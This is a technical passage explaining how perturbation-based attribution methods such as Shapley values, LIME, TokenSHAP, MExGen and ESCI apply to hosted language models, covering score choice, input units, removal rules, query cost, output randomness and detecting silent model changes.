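In the outage example, the model answers with one of two labels, so the probability of "urgent" is an obvious score. But most people use hosted models to write text. If the company asks its model to draft a reply to the customer, someone has to decide how to turn that reply into a number, which pieces of the prompt to switch on and off, and what to put in place of a missing piece. Each decision changes the attribution, so two people can get different attributions for the same reply without either making a mistake.

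### The score

The choice of score matters even for a one-word label. The table shows three sets of exact Shapley values for the outage message, as shares of the total.

| Score | A, "the payment page is down" | B, "since about nine" | C, "please call me back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 77% | 2% | 21% |
| Log-probability of "urgent" | 70% | 1% | 29% |
| Label only (1 for "urgent", 0 for "routine") | 100% | 0% | 0% |

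Logarithms turn ratios into differences. C triples the probability when it is alone (from 0.10 to 0.30) but raises it by only an eighth when A and B are already there (from 0.80 to 0.90), so its contribution to the nearly empty message dominates on the log scale. The last row assumes the model always outputs the more likely label. Copies then get "urgent" if they contain A and "routine" otherwise, so C gets no credit. As *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, a customer who sees only the top answer can detect a change only if it replaces that answer.

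For a written reply $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, the log-probability score is an average over the tokens:

$$v_{\log}(S)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\big(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here $x_S$ is the perturbed prompt that keeps the parts in $S$, and $y_{<t}$ is the original reply before token $t$. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this score when a model's token probabilities are fully available. The score measures how likely the original reply is, word for word, given the perturbed prompt. The model doesn't generate a new reply, so a perturbed prompt that would lead to the same message in different words scores badly. Each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the original reply. If the reply mentions the payment page twice, the model can predict the second mention from the first, so deleting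 the phrase from the prompt barely affects that part of the score.

A customer without log-probabilities can send each perturbed prompt $n$ times and count how many of the new replies $y^{(j)}$ agree with the original:

$$v_{\text{agree}}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y^{(j)}(x_S)\ \text{agrees with}\ y\,\big]$$

For a label, this share is a rough estimate of the label's probability. With 20 repeats and a true share of 0.80, the standard error is 0.09, too large to distinguish 0.80 from 0.90 reliably. Answers with probabilities of 1% and 0.01% will usually both score zero. For free text, someone also has to define what counts as agreement. Lauziere and colleagues list three options for closed models: checking whether the output is correct, checking whether it contains certain text, or having another language model rate it. A narrow check, such as whether the reply promises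 a phone call, at least makes clear what the attribution is about.

The third kind of score compares the new reply $y_S$ with the original by turning each into a vector $e(\cdot)$ and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

$$v_{\text{sim}}(S)=\frac{e(y_S)\cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(y_S)\rVert\,\lVert e(y)\rVert}$$

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares answers using TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give less weight to those that appear in many of the texts. These vectors can miss meaning. With plain word counts, "you will get a refund" has a similarity of 0.91 to "you will not get a refund" and 0 to "we are returning your money". Embeddings, which are language-model vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together, handle paraphrases better, but they make the explanation depend on a second model. No similarity score shows the direction of a change, so a reply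 that drops its apology may lose as much similarity as one that reverses its decision.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, get closer to meaning with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From its raw outputs for implication and contradiction, they calculate

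$$\frac{e^{z_{\text{imply}}}}{e^{z_{\text{imply}}}+e^{z_{\text{contradict}}}}$$

The formula leaves out the "neither" class. A new reply that never mentions refunds neither implies nor contradicts "you will get a refund", but the formula still gives it a score somewhere between the two.

The choice of score can change which parts of the input rank as most important. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed attributions with six scores and compared the rankings. Two of the text-only scores produced rankings with a correlation of 0.75 for a small summarisation model and 0.83 for a question-answering model. Rankings based on log-probabilities clearly differed from the rest. Rezaee and colleagues ran LIME with two scores on a task in which a model writes a short biography from a list of facts. They used string matching between the facts and the biography as a rough guide to which facts mattered.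 LIME's top fact was among the best string matches 94% of the time with a score based only on the output text, but 17% of the time with log-probabilities.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available, because explanations based on them performed best when evaluated with other scores. Where they are not available, BERTScore, which compares two texts using word vectors from a language model, came closest in their summarisation test. The 88 machine-learning practitioners they surveyed rated the BERTScore explanations as more faithful than the log-probability ones. However, they could judge only how convincing the highlighted text looked, so their ratings are weak evidence about which explanations were true of the model.

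### Which hosted models return log-probabilities

One of OpenAI's interfaces can return log-probabilities for each token of the visible answer and for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to its current reference page, *Create chat completion*. The limit was 5 in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). According to the reference page, support for the interface's settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models lists log-probabilities among the features that reasoning models do not support. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported testing each setting on gpt-5-chat-latest and finding that it did not support log-probabilities either.

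| Model | Log-probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models that support the setting | Up to 20 tokens per position | OpenAI's current reference |
| OpenAI reasoning models | Unsupported in 2025; support now varies by model | Microsoft; OpenAI |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | Unsupported | One developer's test |
| GPT-5, Claude | None | *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* |
| Gemini | Only the likeliest tokens | *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* |

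The evidence for the last three rows is secondhand or informal, and providers change these settings between models. A customer can check a particular model by sending one request with the setting switched on.

Twenty tokens are plenty for a choice between "urgent" and "routine". If a label falls outside the top 20, its probability is below 5%, and the customer can use the lowest returned value as an upper limit. Variants of a label, such as "urgent" and "Urgent", may be separate tokens that split the probability, so the customer should add their probabilities. Lauziere and colleagues reweighted their token probabilities to correct for similar competition between tokens.

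For a longer reply, even probabilities for 20 tokens per position are usually not enough. The formula for $v_{\log}$ uses the probability of the original reply under each perturbed prompt, but the interface returns probabilities for the reply the model has just generated. After the two replies diverge, the returned probabilities can't be used in the formula. The customer could supply the opening words of the original reply and request one token at a time, but a chat model may start a new reply instead of continuing the original.

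Reasoning models cause a subtler problem. Let $r$ be the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. The probability that the customer wants is an average over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

$$p(\text{urgent}\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\;p(\text{urgent}\mid x,r)$$

A log-probability returned after one piece of reasoning reflects only the last factor, for that one $r$. Suppose 70% of the possible reasoning texts conclude that the message is urgent and the rest conclude that it is routine. Each request then returns a probability of "urgent" close to 1 or close to 0, never 0.70. Repeating the request and counting the labels recovers 0.70, so for these models the label count is a better score than the log-probability, even though it looks cruder.

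### The units

Suppose a customer sends the three-word message "outage not fixed". The company records the following probabilities of "urgent", again invented.

| Words kept | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| outage | 0.60 |
| not | 0.10 |
| fixed | 0.10 |
| outage not | 0.60 |
| outage fixed | 0.40 |
| not fixed | 0.70 |
| outage not fixed | 0.90 |

The Shapley values depend on how the company splits the message.

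| Split | Shapley values | Top unit |
|---|---|---|
| outage / not / fixed | 0.367, 0.267, 0.167 | outage |
| outage / not fixed | 0.35, 0.45 | not fixed |
| outage not / fixed | 0.65, 0.15 | outage not |

All three splits divide the same 0.80. With single words, "outage" ranks first because "not" and "fixed" share the credit for their combined meaning. When "not fixed" is kept as a phrase, it ranks above "outage". The last split, which a program might produce by cutting the text every two words, attaches "not" to the wrong neighbour. The word-level result also gives "fixed" a positive value, although adding it to "outage" lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.60 to 0.40. A reader would reasonably be puzzled to see "fixed" highlighted as a reason for urgency.

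Tokens can be worse units than words because the model's tokeniser may cut a word in two. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, "Krusty" becomes "Kr" and "usty", and neither piece means anything alone. The essay suggests grouping tokens that belong together, such as the three tokens of the place name "Palm Coast", and switching them on and off as a unit.

Larger units avoid these fragments but hide detail. A sentence may get a value near zero because one clause raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount. Multi-level methods score paragraphs or sentences first and then split only the most important ones into phrases or words, so they will pass over such a sentence if they choose by score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users choose which sentences to refine, so someone who suspects a particular sentence can override the ranking.

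### The removal rule

Deleting "not" from "outage not fixed" leaves "outage fixed", a well-formed message with the opposite meaning. Part of the credit for "not" therefore comes from comparing these two messages. Changing the rule for removing words changes what the original message is compared with.

| Rule | Result for "not" | What the customer's message is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | outage fixed | A message that says the opposite |
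| Placeholder | outage [MASK] fixed | A message with a visible gap |
| Plausible substitute | outage nearly fixed | Another message that a customer might send |

Replacing words with plausible substitutes keeps the text intact, but the result depends on which substitutes are used. If the company replaces "Palm Coast" with the names of other towns, the attribution shows how much it matters that the customer named this town rather than another, not how much it matters that the customer named a town at all. A language model that fills gaps to fit the context can also restore what the company meant to remove. Given "the payment page is ___, please call me back", it may well write "down", and the attribution for "down" will then be too small.

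Deletions and placeholders often leave broken text, and a model may respond to the damage itself. Language models learn mostly from intact text, and developers train chat models to be helpful, so a chat model given a garbled request may ask what the user meant, guess the missing word or comment on the typing error. Its reply then differs from the original reply whatever the missing word was. Some older models were trained to fill in a mask symbol, but a chat model may take it for a redaction or a form to complete, which can be just as disruptive as a deletion. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that masked prompts can differ from the text a model normally receives.

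A simple case shows what damage does to the numbers. Suppose the score depends on the content of the kept parts, $c(S)$, minus a fixed loss $d$ for each of the $M-|S|$ gaps:

$$v(S)=c(S)-d\,(M-|S|)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)=\phi_i(c)+d$$

If each gap left by a deleted part lowers the score by $d$, every part's Shapley value increases by $d$, because restoring any part repairs one gap. With twenty phrases and a loss of 0.02 per gap, the attributions include a total of 0.40 that has nothing to do with content. Adding the same amount to every part doesn't change their ranking, but real damage is uneven. Deleting a verb damages a sentence more than deleting an adverb, so the verb gains more credit.

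The company can check for this by including a few units that plainly should not matter and looking at their values. Lauziere and colleagues did something similar by adding a lone underscore to some prompts, to measure how a token with almost no information affected the models. Their other components were whole instructions and worked examples, so removing one left the rest of the prompt readable. Removing a whole sentence also leaves the rest readable, although it can leave a later "it" or "this" with nothing to refer to.

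### Four methods built for generated text

Researchers have packaged these choices into methods for models that return only text.

| Method | Units | Score | Removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | Tokens or longer strings | TF-IDF similarity of replies | Deletion |
| gSMILE | Words | Distance between replies in a space of word vectors | Deletion or substitution |
| MExGen (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Paragraphs, sentences, phrases, words | Log-probability, or one of several text comparisons | Mask or model-written replacement |
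| ESCI (Rezaee and colleagues) | Sentences | Learned match between prompt and reply | Masking inside a surrogate model |

TokenSHAP subtracts the average score of the copies without a token from the average score of the copies with it. Despite the name, this is not the Shapley formula. It weights every copy equally, so on all eight copies of the outage message it gives the same result as LIME's equal-weight fit. The difference from the Shapley values is small here (for A, TokenSHAP gives 0.625 and the Shapley value is 0.617), but it could be larger in a prompt with stronger interactions.

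Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from a public dataset and comparing the importance of the original and inserted words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for randomly assigned importance values. Random values should show no gap on average, so the 0.017 suggests that about half of TokenSHAP's result could be noise or a side effect of the test. Detecting inserted words is also easier than ranking the original words by importance.

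*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) follows LIME more closely. It scores each new reply by its Wasserstein distance from the original, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of word vectors into the other. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the linear model explained about 70% of the weighted variation in these scores for each of three language models. Separate word effects therefore left about 30% unexplained, even for a six-word question.

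To test accuracy, Dehghani and colleagues marked the keywords in ten prompts by hand and measured how well gSMILE ranked them above the other words. It scored 0.88 for Claude 2.1 and 0.84 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test measures agreement with a person's judgement of which words should matter, so a correct explanation would score badly if the model relied on words the person hadn't marked. Adding one irrelevant token to the end of each prompt considerably changed the set of important words. The overlap between the old and new sets was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, where 1 means identical sets.

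Their evidence of faithfulness is a correlation of 0.994 between these keyword scores and the models' published benchmark accuracy. The correlation is computed from three models, two of which have the same keyword score and nearly the same accuracy. Three such points will lie close to a line almost regardless of the method. A model's general accuracy is also weak evidence that an explanation of its output is right.

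In a more direct test for MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the parts that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output score changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means the method found more influential parts. They compared C-LIME, a version of LIME that changes only a few units at a time, with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, and with leaving out one unit at a time.

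| Task and model | C-LIME | Leave one out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beats PartitionSHAP in every row, but its large leads are on DistilBart, where the researchers had log-probabilities. Flan-UL2, which they accessed through an interface that didn't return log-probabilities, is the closest case to a hosted model, and C-LIME leads by about one point there. Leaving out one unit at a time does nearly as well as C-LIME on the two smaller models. All three models are small or old by current standards, with 306 million to 20 billion parameters.

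In ESCI, Rezaee and colleagues first train a surrogate model on 20,000 examples to recognise which replies go with which prompts. They then train a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the reply. After that, explaining a new reply requires no further queries to the hosted model. But a prompt sentence can match a reply without having influenced it, and Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal.

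The paper's main test measured how much better the target sentence survived when the model received only the selected sentences than when it received only the remaining ones. On the biography task with Llama 3.1, the gap in implication score was 0.108 for ESCI and 0.131 for LIME at sentence level. With Gemma 2, it was 0.228 and 0.250. LIME was therefore slightly better on both models, although it needed about 1,000 queries for each prompt. With Llama 3.1, simple string matching came sixth of eight methods on the implication score but first on log-probability. For GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model explained, the paper reports how far ESCI's choices agreed with those of other language models, which does not test whether the selected sentences influenced the reply.

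### Long answers, tools and several turns

All of these scores become less reliable as the reply gets longer. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, and deleting one phrase from the prompt lowers the log-probability of the decisive word, "approved", by 3. The average log-probability then falls by 0.015. Deleting another phrase might lower the log-probability of ten polite but unimportant tokens by 0.5 each, lowering the average by 0.025. The second phrase ranks higher although it affected only the tone. A similarity score over the whole text has the same weakness.

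The alternative is to explain one part of the reply at a time. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a table with one number for each pair of input and output tokens, or 48 numbers for an eight-token question and a six-token answer. A 300-token prompt and a 200-token reply would produce 60,000, too many to read. ESCI explains one target sentence, which is more practical, but a sentence has both content and style. In one example from Rezaee and colleagues, the prompt asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ends with "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the reply, ESCI assigned 0.82 to the request for a simple explanation, while GPT-4o assigned 0.70 to the question and nothing to that request. Both answers are defensible, because the question determined the sentence's content and the request determined its wording.

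Tools add steps between the prompt and the reply. A model that handles refunds might look up the order, read the result and then write to the customer. If the company deletes a phrase from the prompt and lets the model call its tools again, the attribution includes the phrase's effect on which tool the model called and what came back. But the tools then run for every perturbed prompt, which is unacceptable if one of them issues refunds. Replaying recorded results is safe but leaves out any influence the phrase had through the lookup, and a perturbed prompt may lead to a call with no recorded result. The company can explain the tool call and the reply separately, starting with the tool call. The tool's name is a label, so the share of repeated runs that choose the same tool works well as a score, provided the company intercepts each call before it runs.

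Conversations are harder still, because each of the model's replies becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose a customer writes "my order arrived broken", the model answers "I'm sorry your order arrived broken", and two messages later it offers a replacement. Deleting the customer's sentence may change nothing, since the model's reply repeats the fact. If either sentence is enough to produce the offer, leaving out one at a time gives both sentences a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives half the credit to the customer's complaint and half to the model's repetition of it. Regenerating the model's replies after each deletion would fix this but could break the rest of the conversation, because a later message such as "yes, the second option" may refer to something missing from the new replies. Horovicz and Goldshmidt leave conversations to future work, and Rezaee and colleagues tested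 only single prompts and replies.

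## Cost, randomness and whether the explanation repeats

Suppose the company has settled on a score, a list of parts and a removal rule. It explains the "urgent" label on Monday, repeats the explanation on Friday and gets different numbers. There are four possible causes. The company may have used too few perturbed prompts, so each result depends on which ones it happened to draw. The model may have answered the same perturbed prompts differently. The provider may have changed the model without changing its name. Or someone may have used LIME on Monday and Kernel SHAP on Friday. Paying for more queries helps only with the first two causes.

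### The price of one explanation

Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. If a prompt averages $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens and an answer $t_{\text{out}}$ tokens, at prices of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ dollars per million tokens, then $n$ perturbed prompts cost

$$\frac{n\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If an explanation uses 1,000 perturbed prompts of 2,000 tokens each, with 300-token answers, and the model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs $8 and the output $6. The explanation therefore costs $14, compared with 1.4 cents for the answer it explains.

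| Variation | Cost |
|---|---|
| As above | $14.00 |
| One-token labels instead of 300-token answers | $8.02 |
| 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, charged as output | $54.00 |
| Explanations for 50 messages | $700.00 |

The two prices are round figures, so the provider's current prices would give a more accurate estimate. At the prices Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4o ($2.50 and $10), the same explanation would cost $8. Their experiments used about $20,000 worth of calls to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.

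### Too few perturbed prompts

An explanation can change between runs even if the model always gives the same score to the same copy. In the outage example, phrase C ("please call me back") adds 0.10 in two of the six possible orders and 0.20 in the other four. A company that estimates C's Shapley value from two random orders will get 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20, depending on which orders it draws. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders drawn, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

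*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how well the importance rankings from different explanation settings agreed on text classification tasks. Agreement had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as the texts got longer. The paper's proposed reason is that the number of possible word combinations grows quickly, so a sample misses some that strongly affect the label. The paper also found that two explanations can have a very small mean squared error between them and still rank the words differently. For example, attributions of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 differ from 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 by a mean squared error of less than 0.0003, but they rank the words in the opposite order.

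*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found the same problem in tabular data. In an example from a German credit dataset, two runs of the same SHAP estimator produced different dominant factors for the same applicant, although the model's prediction did not change. A newer estimator brought the sizes of the values closer together, but its rankings were about as unstable as those from ordinary random sampling.

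The company can avoid sampling if it divides the text into ten parts or fewer. Ten parts give 1,024 possible copies, so scoring all of them takes about as many model calls as scoring 1,000 random ones. Merging phrases into ten larger units loses some detail but removes the sampling error.

### Random answers

A language model chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score of $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

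$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In theory the answer should always be the same, because the token with the highest score takes all the probability as $T$ approaches zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating prompts at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The wording still overlapped heavily, with average similarities of 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 means identical vocabulary. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

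*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) traces the remaining variation to how providers serve models. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different graphics processors. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned log-probabilities fluctuated around an average.

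These fluctuations matter most when the model's probability is far from both 0 and 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across processors, batch sizes and models, and found negligible variation near 0 and 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. The full outage message scores 0.90, which should be fairly stable, but deleting phrases from it produces several copies that score 0.30 or 0.70, within the range of significant variation. The attribution depends on the scores of those copies.

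Some models don't let the customer set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is one of them, and describes three runs of the model on the same task to see how much the results varied. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but GPT-5 produced the same number of valid test cases in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements. A steady average is enough for someone choosing a model, but not for explaining a single answer to the customer whose message had to wait.

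If the company has only labels to work with, the randomness of the answers becomes expensive. Suppose it wants to know whether one perturbed prompt has a 0.70 chance of "urgent" and another 0.75. It asks for $n$ answers to each and requires the difference to be at least two standard errors:

$$n=\frac{4\,[\,0.70(0.30)+0.75(0.25)\,]}{(0.75-0.70)^2}=636$$

That is about 640 answers per prompt. Scoring all 1,000 perturbed prompts this precisely would cost nearly $9,000.

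An attribution doesn't need this much precision for every prompt, because it averages over many of them. If the company spreads 1,000 single answers evenly over the eight versions of the outage message, LIME's equal-weight fit has a standard error of 0.024 for each phrase. The true coefficients are 0.625 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.175 for C, so the company can be confident that C matters and that A matters more, but it can't distinguish B's coefficient from zero. For a longer message, separating two parts whose coefficients differ by 0.05 takes at most about 3,200 answers, or $45, if each copy keeps each part with probability one half. The company therefore spends its money better by sending many different copies once each than by sending a few copies hundreds of times.

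Setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness, but it also changes the score. The model then nearly always returns the more likely label, so a copy with a 0.55 chance of "urgent" counts the same as one with a 0.95 chance. Labels for copies near 0.50 can still change between runs. Log-probabilities avoid both problems and leave only the small variation from serving, but they work only if the provider returns them and the model doesn't reason first.

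### What random answers do to Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof assumes that each combination of parts has one fixed score. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley properties still hold when a model's answers vary for the same input.

The first property to fail is local accuracy, which they call efficiency. In the order A, B, C, the score of A alone appears twice, first as a gain over the empty message and then as the starting point for adding B. With fixed scores the two appearances cancel. Suppose instead that the company queries the model afresh each time and estimates A's score as 0.74 the first time and 0.66 the second:

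$$(0.74-0.10)+(0.80-0.66)+(0.90-0.80)=0.88$$

The contributions should add up to 0.80. Other orders will have errors of their own, and nothing guarantees that they cancel.

Two more properties hold only in a weak sense. Symmetry requires two parts that contribute equally to get equal values, and the null-player property requires a part that never changes the score to get zero. Naudot and colleagues prove that both hold if the company observes exactly equal scores. Random answers rarely produce exactly equal scores, so a phrase that doesn't affect the model's answers will usually get a small positive or negative value.

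These errors average out over many runs. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts weighted scores, so its results centre on the Shapley values of the average scores. Naudot and colleagues point out that repeated sampling makes the values steadier but doesn't make them add up exactly.

Their other remedy is to store the first answer for each combination and reuse it wherever that combination appears. The stored scores are fixed, so all the properties hold again, and the company needs far fewer calls. The table gives the number of calls for ten phrases and their cost at 1.4 cents per call.

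| Method | Calls | Cost | Do the values add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, fresh answer every time | 10,240 | $143.36 | Not guaranteed |
| Shapley values, stored answers | 1,024 | $14.34 | Yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of three phrases | 64 | $0.90 | Not guaranteed |
| Leave out one phrase at a time | 11 | $0.15 | Not guaranteed |

The sliding window varies three neighbouring phrases at a time and leaves the rest of the message unchanged. It can violate symmetry, because a phrase's value depends on which neighbours share its window.

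Storing answers makes the model look less random than it is, a serious drawback that Naudot and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose B has no effect, and the model returns "urgent" 80% of the time with or without it. The company stores one answer per combination, and by chance the full message gets "urgent" while the copy without B gets "routine". That comparison alone gives B a credit of one third. Recomputing from the stored answers will reproduce the credit exactly, whether or not the explanation is stable.

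Naudot and colleagues tested the methods by giving gpt-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. They compared the results with Shapley values computed from fresh answers. Shapley values computed from stored answers had the steadiest similarity to these reference values, while the similarity for leaving out one symptom fluctuated with the number of symptoms. Even a perfect method would not have matched the reference values exactly, because the model's answers vary randomly.

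### A changed model behind the same name

Repeated sampling can't fix an explanation that changed because the model did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases from 2025. Modified system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times, and infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. An attribution that sent 1,000 queries during that peak could have included 160 degraded answers. If the company running the attribution sends the copies of the prompt in random order, such answers add noise. If it sends all the copies without phrase A first and a fault begins halfway through, the fault will look like an effect of A.

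An update can change a model's explanations without changing its accuracy. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared 100 models that differed only in the randomness of their training and all scored 100% on the test set. Their explanations were quite stable on a very simple task and slightly less stable when the words in the training sentences were shuffled. The paper's explanation method needs access to the model's internals, so the size of the effect may differ for SHAP and LIME.

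Customers can test for a change from outside. The cheapest test, from Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper, needs log-probabilities. The customer sends "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities of the top tokens. After repeating this $N$ times in each of two periods, the customer averages each token's log-probability within each period and calculates

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

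where $m$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. To find out whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, the customer shuffles the responses between the periods many times and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In experiments on small open models, this test could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints (addresses where providers serve particular models) for over four months. They flagged 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks (about 2.2 per endpoint per year) and 11 across 71 at Chutes (about 0.8). They had no independent record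 of what the providers had done. The test works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, which were 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

The 2026 method uses only output tokens, from prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. Suppose an update raises the raw score of one tied token by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 0.500 to 0.505, which is too small a change to notice. At 0.01, it rises to 0.881. Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. On most production endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method performed as well as tests based on log-probabilities, and cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only output text. It needs a low temperature,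 so it may not work on models that don't let users change that setting. The prompts can also stop being tied after an update, which is why *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all endpoints. Its statistics let the user check continuously for a change and stop at any point.

If the model has public weights, the customer can compare the hosted version with a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the customer sends 100 prompts to the provider once each and runs each of them 100 times on the local copy. The customer scores every reply by how predictable its tokens are under the local model, then ranks each hosted reply among the 100 local replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the hosted replies should be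 spread evenly over the ranks.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on models that a provider might substitute to save money, including quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits. They varied the share of requests sent to the substitute and averaged the detection rate over all shares. An average of 1 would mean the substitute was always detected, whatever its share of requests.

| Substitute | Average detection rate |
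|---|---|
| 4-bit version of the same model | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 8-bit version of the same model | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The test falsely reports a change about 5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for 8-bit versions. Among live services, it flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. An older test flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face in every trial, but only because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, it flagged the model in 21% of trials. A company that compares replies as text should strip out such formatting first.

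These tests can show that something changed, but not why, or whether the change affected a particular explanation. The company has to recompute the explanation to find out whether it was affected.

### A different method

Two methods can disagree even when neither has any error. For phrase C, the exact Shapley value is 0.167 and LIME gives 0.175 or 0.136, all from the same eight scores. The methods weight comparisons differently, so extra queries would not make their values agree.

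Researchers knew about such disagreements before they began explaining large language models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* cites earlier work in which different methods disagreed substantially about the same model and input, and extends the finding to repeated runs of a single method. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) altered input texts and checked how much the explanations changed. For BERT, a language model from 2018, LIME was even less stable than leaving out one word at a time. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, which adds a source of variation that leaving out one word lacks.

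The newer models in the same study did better. The study compared the five most important tokens before and after each alteration, dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists that share four of their five tokens score 0.67.

| Model | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 0.85 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 0.89 |

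The newer models' top tokens mostly stayed the same, which is encouraging for explaining large models. However, these figures come from leaving out one token at a time on classification tasks. The LIME comparison covered only BERT, so LIME could still be unstable on Llama 70B. The study also altered the input, while the company in the example wants to know whether explaining the same message again gives the same result.

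### Explaining a cheaper model instead

To avoid most of the cost, Liu and colleagues propose explaining a small, cheap model (the proxy) and using its explanation for the expensive one, after checking that the two models behave alike.

The first check covers a whole task. They take inputs to which both models give the same answer and compute an explanation from each model. They then measure fidelity, the share of perturbed prompts for which an explanation correctly predicts the expensive model's answer. For input $i$, with $q_{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_{\text{own}}$ as the fidelities of the two explanations, they calculate

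$$d_i=q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{own}}(x_i)$$

They continue until a 99% confidence interval for the average of $d_i$ lies entirely above or below zero, or until they have used 50 inputs. The proxy passes only if the interval lies above zero, meaning that its explanations achieve at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own. The second check compares the two models' answers on each new input. If the answers match, the user explains the proxy, and otherwise pays to explain the expensive model.

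Liu and colleagues report a cost reduction of 88.2%, but their detailed results for GPT-4o show average savings of 71% to 89%, depending on the task and method. The saving also depends on volume, because the first check requires explanations of the expensive model. Fifty of these cost $700 at $14 each, so the method would not save money for a company with only three decisions to explain.

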